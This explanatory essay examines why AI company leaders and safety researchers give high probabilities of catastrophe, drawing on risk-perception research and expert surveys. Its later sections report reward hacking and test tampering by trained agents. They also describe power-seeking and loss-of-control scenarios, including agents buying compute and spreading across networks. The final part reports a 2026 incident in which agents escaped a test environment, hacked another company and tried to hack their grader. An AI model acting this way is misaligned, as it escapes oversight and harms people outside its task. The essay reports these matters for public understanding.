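# Why many builders of advanced AI report a high risk of catastrophe

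## What risk perception research predicts about people who build a technology

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a catastrophe usually means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People often state the risk as a personal probability, known informally as p(doom). The term has no standard outcome or time limit, so two people who both answer 10% may hold quite different views. One may mean extinction within ten years, and the other any lasting loss of control, however distant.

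Some of the people who give high figures for the risk of catastrophe are builders, meaning people whose work advances AI systems. They fall into four groups. Company leaders run frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Safety researchers study how AI systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. Other lab staff include engineers who train models and turn them into products. Academic authors publish AI research, and many of them have never worked at a frontier lab.

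Several company leaders and many safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Psychological research on perceived risk since the 1970s gives reason to expect lower numbers, because it suggests that people who know a technology well, help develop it and benefit from it will consider it safer than outsiders do.

### How psychologists measure perceived risk

Specialists tend to define risk by the probability and size of a harm. Ann Bostrom (1997) points out in *Risk Perceptions* that they can still disagree, since an expert who looks only at the worst outcome may judge a risk differently from one who averages over all outcomes. Lay people also consider many other qualities, such as whether they chose the risk and whether it frightens them. The psychometric paradigm is the research programme that explains perceived risk by how people rate hazards on such qualities.

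Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues introduced a method for studying risk perception in 1978, with members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands as participants. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, using almost the same procedure. Participants receive a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. One group sorts them from least to most risky, gives the least risky item a 10 and scores the rest against it, so a 20 means twice as risky. A second group does the same for benefit to society. Everyone then rates all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, one scale at a time. The table gives the scales and the average ratings of two hazards in the 2013 study.

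| Characteristic | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Immediacy | immediate harm | delayed harm | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Control through skill or diligence | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 |
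| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Common or dread | people think of it calmly | gut-level dread | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 |

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. In the 2013 data the two knowledge scales had a correlation of 0.85 across the 30 hazards, and dread and severity one of 0.75. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that would reproduce such correlations. With two factors, it approximates each rating (after putting all nine scales on a common footing) as

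rating ≈ *a* × (the hazard's score on factor 1) + *b* × (the hazard's score on factor 2).

Each characteristic has its own weights *a* and *b*, called loadings, which are the same for every hazard. Fox-Glassman and Weber found loadings of −0.34 and −0.88 for control. Because the two factors are uncorrelated, the squares of a characteristic's loadings add up to the share of its variation that the factors capture, which is about 90% for control. Over all nine scales, the share was 84%.

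Factor 1 is the unknown factor and factor 2 is the dread factor, names that Slovic used in *Perception of risk* (1987), a review in *Science*. A hazard scores high on the unknown factor if people see it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. It scores high on the dread factor if they see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and fatal. The factors have changed slightly over time. In 1978 lack of control loaded mainly on the unknown factor, but by 2013 it was one of the main components of the dread factor.

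Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, concluded that lay people's risk ratings follow the dread factor closely but are only weakly related to the unknown factor.

### Familiarity, control and benefit

Familiarity is the most obvious reason to expect builders to be calm about a technology's risks. Someone who works with a hazard every day mostly sees nothing go wrong. Slovic and colleagues give the example of bad drivers, who speed and tailgate but make many trips without a crash, while the news shows them accidents that happen to other people. At the time, a fatal accident occurred about once in 3.5 million trips, so even a long clean record was weak evidence of skill. An engineer who has trained a dozen AI models without disaster likewise has only weak evidence of safety. Experience also doesn't reliably show people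 what they have overlooked. The same researchers showed car mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The mechanics averaged about 15 years in the trade, but they were about as poor as lay people at noticing that some causes were missing.

The rating studies give mixed support to the idea that familiarity lowers perceived risk. If familiarity only made a technology seem better understood, it would affect the unknown factor, which hardly matters to perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber even found that better-known hazards seemed riskier. With the other eight characteristics held constant, each one-point increase in how precisely those exposed know the risk was associated with a risk rating about 17 points higher, on a scale where the average hazard scored around 30. Smoking and handguns, for example, are familiar, and people rate them as very dangerous. Newer hazards did seem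 riskier, as expected, by about 14 points for each point towards "new". Familiarity probably lowers perceived risk mostly through the dread scale, whose low end describes risks that people have learned to live with.

A builder also has some control over the technology, and people tend to feel safer when they are in control. That feeling can be partly an illusion of control, the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for an unwarranted belief that one's own skill or choices govern an outcome. Most drivers consider themselves better than average, and Bostrom reports that, across many kinds of hazard, people generally think they are at less risk than others. An engineer at a frontier lab really can retrain a misbehaving model or argue for delaying its release. The illusion would begin if the engineer felt the same confidence about things no one at the lab can control, such as a rival's decisions or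 the behaviour of a much more capable system.

The rating studies neither establish nor refute an effect of control on how much risk a builder perceives. They compare hazards with one another, using ratings averaged over all participants, whereas a prediction about builders requires comparing people who judge the same hazard. In 1978, control and perceived risk were almost uncorrelated across the 30 hazards (−0.04), and in the 2013 regression, greater controllability was associated with higher perceived risk. But even if handguns rank as both controllable and deadly on average, the person holding the gun can feel safer than the person across the room.

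Finucane, Alhakami and Slovic ran experiments on perceived benefit, starting from an oddity in how people rate hazards. Risk and benefit should rise together to some degree, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, yet people often rate riskier things as less beneficial. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, had American participants rate hazards for both risk and benefit, and found this inverse pattern on two measures. The pattern was linked to people's overall evaluation of an activity. Those who liked it tended to call it useful and safe, and those who disliked it tended to call it useless and dangerous. The proposed explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which a person judges risk and benefit from one overall feeling. The 1994 data also allowed another explanation, that participants might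 have worked out a net balance of good and bad and reported it on both scales.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to separate the explanations. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 hazards for risk and for benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, and the rest had as long as they liked. Haste should weaken the inverse pattern if it came from carefully netting risk against benefit, and strengthen it if it came from a quick feeling. The average correlation within a single person's ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that only just approached statistical significance. The contrast was sharper when each hazard was analyzed separately, with significant negative correlations for 13 of the 23 under time pressure and for 2 without it.

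The second experiment is more relevant to builders because it tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risk also changed their view of its benefit, and vice versa. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about each that described only its risk or only its benefit, as either high or low, and rated all three again. Among students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Its perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. The texts shifted the intended rating in only half of cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and against the prediction 23% of the time.

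Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high benefit lowered perceived risk by about 0.6 of a point on average, but texts about low benefit did not raise it. The finding therefore held up well for people who, presumably like AI's builders, think a technology very useful, but outsiders who see little use in AI need not fear it more for that reason. Efendic and colleagues also stress that neither experiment measured whether feeling links the two judgments, so less emotional reasoning could produce the same result. The texts about high benefit described gains to society, such as nuclear power reducing dependence on imported oil. Having a salary, company shares or a life's work at stake might well strengthen the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

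### A worked example

Suppose an outsider and an engineer at a frontier lab both rate advanced AI on the nine scales. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Scale (1 to 7) | Outsider | Engineer | Why they might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 6 | 3 | The engineer chose this work |
| Immediate to delayed | 5 | 5 | Both think mainly of later systems |
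| Known to unknown, among those exposed | 6 | 4 | The engineer is among the exposed and has seen test results |
| Known to unknown, in science | 6 | 4 | The engineer follows research on how models fail |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2 | 5 | The engineer can retrain a model |
| New to old | 1 | 3 | The engineer has years of experience with such models |
| Chronic to catastrophic | 6 | 4 | The engineer thinks of bugs and misuse first |
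| Common to dread | 6 | 3 | Daily work wears dread down |
| Not fatal to fatal | 5 | 3 | The failures the engineer has seen were mostly harmless |

In its 2013 form, the dread factor combines five of the scales: voluntariness, control, catastrophe, dread and severity. With the control scale reversed so that a high number means little control, the outsider averages 5.8 on these five and the engineer 3.2. These averages are close to those that participants in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study gave nuclear power (5.6) and X-rays (3.2), respectively. The participants also gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and X-rays a score of 20. If both raters follow the same pattern as these participants, the outsider should find AI about three times as risky as the engineer does, before any effect of benefit widens the gap.

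The factor of three is only a rough guide. Handguns average about 4.0 on the same five scales, well below nuclear power, but received the highest risk score, 77. A risk score is also not a probability, so nobody can convert the ratio into a predicted p(doom). The example suggests only that the engineer's figure should be the lower one.

### The weak link

All of this assumes that builders judge risk the way lay people do, but the early studies suggest that experts judge it differently. In *Rating the Risks*, a follow-up to the 1978 study, three lay groups and a group of experts rated the 30 hazards on the nine characteristics. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk judgments almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' risk judgments were unrelated to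 any of the nine characteristics and instead followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year.

The experts' ratings on the nine scales, however, looked much like everyone else's. That undercuts an earlier step in the worked example, where the engineer and the outsider rate advanced AI differently. The engineer may well agree with the outsider that it is new, dreadful and hard to control, so that their two columns barely differ, and may then set those qualities aside when judging how large the risk is. The prediction about builders thus extends findings about lay people to a group that those findings may not fit. The experts in that study cannot stand in for builders either, because they rated items ranging from food colouring to police work, too wide a range for anyone to have built them all.

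The experts' method also gives no clear estimate for AI. They could judge risk by annual deaths because counts or estimates existed for most of the 30 hazards. Human extinction has no such record, so a builder who wants to reason as those experts did has to rely on judgment about systems that nobody has built yet. Slovic and colleagues warn that experts who go beyond their data may be as overconfident as anyone else. They cite a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. Such overconfidence can make an estimate too high as easily as too low.

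Builders' familiarity with AI, their control over it and the benefits they get from it are each some reason to expect them to worry less about it than outsiders do, though the evidence comes mostly from lay people. Yet several company leaders and many safety researchers give odds of catastrophe that few people would accept for a bridge or an aircraft. Either the pattern found in lay people does not apply to them, or something else outweighs it.

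## Which builders report high risk, and how high

Public lists of p(doom) figures often leave out the outcome, the time limit or the assumptions behind a number. They also mix company leaders with professors, investors and podcast hosts.

### What the numbers refer to

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that people use "doom" to mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment (humans survive but lose control of their future for good) or existential catastrophe in general. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article on the public alarm of September 2026, the word also covers both attacks by people using powerful AI and AI systems that escape human control. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics may therefore report the same risk of doom as someone who worries mainly about rogue AI.

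One person can also give different figures for different outcomes. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, meaning work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and he joined the company's board in September 2026. In a 2023 post he gave two estimates, either of which could be taken as his p(doom): about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

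Takeover and extinction are different outcomes as well. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would eventually lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09,

or about a 9% chance of extinction by this route. So "35%" and "9%" can describe the same opinion.

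Some figures also depend on an assumption. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, put the risk at 50% if someone creates superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A person who agreed with Irving but thought superintelligence only 60% likely would put the overall risk from it at 30%.

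### Company leaders and well-known scientists

The table lists estimates from company leaders, scientists and one investor, with the outcome and any time limit.

| Person | Role at the time | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Sept 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | June 2026 | 10–25% | Collapse of civilisation | None |
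| Elon Musk | Head of the company behind the Grok models | By 2025 | Up to 20% | "Doom", not defined further | None |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Oct 2025 | Above zero, no number | "Doom", not defined further | None |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Feb 2024 | Above zero, no number | "Doom", not defined further | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, formerly at Google | June 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
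| Yoshua Bengio | Professor in Montreal | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| Marc Andreessen | Technology investor | June 2024 | 0% | "Doom", not defined further | None |

Amodei's 25% is probably the figure people quote most often from a company leader. Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington. Amodei replied that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, with no room for a mixed result, so he was probably describing two broad futures, and his estimate for extinction alone could be well below 25%.

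Amodei's other statements don't estimate the risk of extinction either. In a Bloomberg documentary, he put the odds of civilisation collapsing at 10% to 25%, according to *Dario Amodei's full picture*, an article in The AI Corner newsletter. Humanity could recover from a collapse, so that outcome is milder than extinction or a permanent loss of control. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he warned that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. That warning doesn't indicate how likely he thinks such intervention is.

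Amodei is also enthusiastic about the technology. In Fortune (2025), he traced this to his father's death in 2006 from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. He considers himself an optimist and sees AI as the only way to solve biological problems too complex for people. Under the affect heuristic, such strong feelings about the benefits should have lowered his estimate of the risk, so either they didn't or his estimate would have been even higher without them.

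Musk's view is similarly mixed. After his company released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

Of the four people who run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company, two have given figures of 10% or more. The other two, Altman and Hassabis, avoid numbers. Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis called it worth researching very carefully. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, described himself as optimistic in a 2025 podcast but also called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Opinions can differ within a company too. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a range of 0% to 10% in July 2025, while Amodei's lowest figure is 10%.

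In a 2024 discussion with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hinton said he put the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the arguments. He lowered this to 10–20%, the figure he gives publicly, to take account of other people's views. Averaging the public figure with his peers' estimates therefore counts the peers' views twice.

Bengio partly explained his final estimate of about 20%. He thought there was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for some chance that such an attack would fail or fall short of catastrophe.

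### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI, as well as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer.

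The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence rather than a longer letter, to win broad agreement. It gives no probability or date. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% can sign it as sincerely as someone who thinks it is 50%, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million. The signatures are good evidence that the leaders of three frontier labs were willing to publicly call extinction a serious possibility, but no evidence that any of them put its probability at 10% or more.

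### Leaders and scientists who dismiss the risk

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the kind of AI that all the frontier labs now build. Yet LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he also expects engineers to design them safely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) accordingly matches his estimate with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI".

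The gap between LeCun and his former collaborators is too large for differing definitions to explain. Christiano's estimate for a broad outcome is about 2.5 times his estimate for a narrower one, and for Shlegeris the ratio is 4. Amodei's 25% is at least 2,500 times LeCun's estimate. Even if extinction made up only a tenth of Amodei's 25%, that portion would be at least 250 times LeCun's estimate.

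Grady Booch, an American software engineer, goes further than LeCun. He has compared the chance of doom to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves into one corner and suffocates him. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and later led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem is too distant to work on, and someone could agree with that and still think the eventual risk is substantial.

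Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier labs use to train their models. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He claimed Amodei believes AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that and, Fortune reported, called the claim "the most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. Huang finds the warnings excessive, but he didn't give a probability in these remarks. Andreessen did give one, 0%, which taken literally means that catastrophe is impossible.

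Huang and Andreessen have as much at stake in AI's success as Amodei and Musk do. Huang's company sells to nearly every lab, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Yet their estimates of the risk are low, while Amodei's and Musk's are high, so neither a financial stake nor long familiarity with AI is enough to determine whether someone's estimate is high or low.

### Safety researchers

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has given one of the most precise high estimates from inside a frontier lab. When his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger publicly supported him. Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human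 control. His estimate is lower than Amodei's 25%, but it is a stronger claim because it covers only extinction within ten years.

Other lab researchers have given very wide ranges, which mostly reflect their uncertainty. Jan Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, said 10% to 90% in July 2023, when he was leading alignment work at OpenAI. Current lists still include the 5% to 50% that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave in a 2011 online interview, long before the models that prompted today's debate. Some of the highest figures come from people who have left the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, has said 70% to 80%, and David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who once led a safety team at Anthropic, has said 85%.

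People who announce their p(doom) in interviews may not be typical of safety researchers. A survey from February 2026 covered a broader but still select group, the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

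Some of the spread in the answers comes from respondents reading the question differently. Of several who explained what they had counted, one put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which this person thought need not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human was gone. Respondents who expected AI to reach human level sooner also tended to see more risk, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year and the estimated risk).

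Not all the attendees built AI at a frontier lab, and the organisers had invited people who already worked on existential risk, so few sceptics were likely to be among them. Even so, the lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median in the largest survey of AI researchers to ask about extinction.

### Academic authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each person received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone was also asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

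The table shows the results alongside those from the summit. The outcome in the first four rows is human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 2023 questions also described the disempowerment as severe.

| Group and question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026: before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% | At least 75% |
| AI authors, 2023: within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
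| AI authors, 2023: no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI authors, 2023: because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI authors, 2023: "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison because their questions cover roughly the same outcome over a similar period. The safety leaders' median is five times the AI authors' median.

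The means for AI researchers are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, but the mean is 16.6%, close to what the survey found for the question with no time limit. Most of the researchers are therefore less worried than a headline giving the mean would suggest, but the median doesn't show how worried the minority is. On the question about long-run outcomes, one researcher in ten gave extremely bad results at least a 25% chance.

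Small changes of wording also mattered. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet researchers asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, and those asked the broader one gave 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. The exact medians deserve little weight, but in all four versions the typical author gave a figure well above zero and well below the safety leaders' 25%.

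Researchers' estimates of the risk of an extremely bad outcome have not risen steadily as AI has improved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, even though the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reports that the median was already 5% in 2016. It also describes a 2019 survey by another team, in which the median was 2%, and a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, in which 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a war would probably leave survivors, so that threshold is lower than extinction.

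The 2023 figures are now three years old, which is a long time in this field. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, repeated it in 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* on the method still listed those results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since. It is not known whether recent advances in AI have changed the typical researcher's estimate.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a University College London survey, collected in June and July 2024, mostly from people in universities and research organisations. Only 3.4% of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) all came up more often.

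A strict count may miss related worries. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. Because one answer could fall into up to three categories, the strict count and these two shares together cover at most 8.4% of answers. On either count, few researchers named losing control of AI, or extinction, as their top concern.

The two sets of results are compatible, although O'Donovan and colleagues see theirs as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives and criticise surveys that collect probabilities from researchers. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance at some distant date and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question measured researchers' priorities rather than the probabilities that AI Impacts asked for, so the 3.4% can't be used to estimate how many researchers think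 extinction is likely.

### A different puzzle for each group

Academic authors partly fit the pattern from risk perception research. In the University College London survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. Yet half of the authors in the 2023 survey gave extinction or something similar a chance of 5% or more, rather than dismissing the risk as LeCun does, and this needs explaining.

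Safety researchers depart furthest from the pattern, but their high figures are the least surprising, because people who think AI may destroy humanity have an obvious reason to take a job trying to prevent it. It is harder to explain why some of them, including Hubinger, do that job at a company building the technology they fear.

Company leaders disagree about the risk, so a factor they all share can't fully explain their views. A full explanation has to cover why Amodei and Musk give high figures while building the technology, and why Huang, who sells them the hardware, finds such warnings excessive.

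The psychological research should describe the other lab staff best, yet they are the least studied group. The AI Impacts survey included researchers in industry, whose median was also at least 5%, but "industry" covers far more than the frontier labs. The engineer in the earlier worked example, who was expected to be calmer than an outsider, may be typical of the people who build these systems, though no survey described here can confirm it.

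## The builders' own account: what they fear is a system that does not exist yet

The simplest explanation for a high estimate is that the person giving it has looked at the evidence and found the danger large. Builders who have published their reasoning mostly fear a successor that current research is helping to create, not the models people use today. Their argument has four steps: AI is becoming more capable, it increasingly helps to build better AI, nobody knows how to reliably align a system smarter than the people overseeing it, and a failure could be permanent.

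### From better models to permanent loss of control

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics.

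AI's skill at programming also speeds up AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

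These figures measure activity, and eight times as much code probably doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Anthropic said in the report with its code figures that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that it would not inevitably become able to. But Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, thinks this could happen soon, with each version of Claude building the next.

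Christiano (2026) explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that full automation would matter so much because AI systems doing the research could find improvements that make them better at it, though good ideas also get harder to find. Suppose these systems take a year to double their research output. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 years and the one after that about 0.56 years, so progress accelerates. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the next one takes 1.25 years and progress slows. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow progress.

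Christiano considers the evidence on this very uncertain, but he thinks the feedback may be strong enough to produce superintelligence. In that case, algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than they have in the roughly nine years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano's estimate ranges from several months to several years.

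The third step concerns how labs train AI agents. They use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model earns points, called reward, for success. An agent rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. Christiano worries that a much more capable agent could learn to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks because doing so helps it get reward, or something that accompanied reward in training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

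Engineers usually learn from failures and fix them. A system that can outwit its operators might prevent the repair, so these builders think a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he says most people could then die. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how people might lose control: AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

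Keeping a dangerous model inside the lab may not be enough either, because someone could steal it or the methods behind it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview in which Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated" intruders recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the labs' work on algorithms.

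In his statement of 9 September 2026, Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By mid-November, he was describing the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026). This was partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

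Christiano also said that if developers went ahead at full speed, the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three, and the risk of a takeover was significantly more than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists is well above

0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 30%.

Most of the disagreement about short-term risk could therefore come from the second step alone. In a November 2026 conversation, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, put it at about 20%. Both meant a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement that makes AI more competent than any human expert. If both thought such an explosion had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, it would add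 about 6 percentage points to Erdil's estimate of short-term risk and more than 15 to Kokotajlo's.

### What insiders see first

Staff at frontier labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public does and have early training data on later models months in advance, according to Axios. The same article contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI mostly for searches and emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day. The two may disagree about where AI is heading partly because they have seen different systems.

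Some insiders have had a much longer lead over the public. In mid-2023 an internal OpenAI project produced the first results that convinced Pachocki his team could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of written thoughts. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. OpenAI released its first reasoning model more than a year later, in September 2024.

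Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* divides what insiders learn early into safety research, model capabilities, and algorithmic improvements. It also notes that a two-month lead matters more when progress is faster. Someone with that lead would see systems about 12% better than the public ones if capability doubled every year, and twice as good if it doubled every two months.

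Outsiders can check only part of this. Pachocki expects AI to start improving itself within a few years "based on internal results", as Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases him in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same title as the essay. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge how strong those results are. But labs do publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's June 2026 report also included previously unreleased internal data.

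In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This was the most alarming evidence of the year, and the public learned of it fairly quickly. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new frontier models in response. Similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

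Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall well short of extinction or a permanent loss of control, but he expects the potential damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards. The incident supports the claim that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them. But Amodei's forecast depends on safety methods improving more slowly than AI's abilities, and the incident doesn't show that they will.

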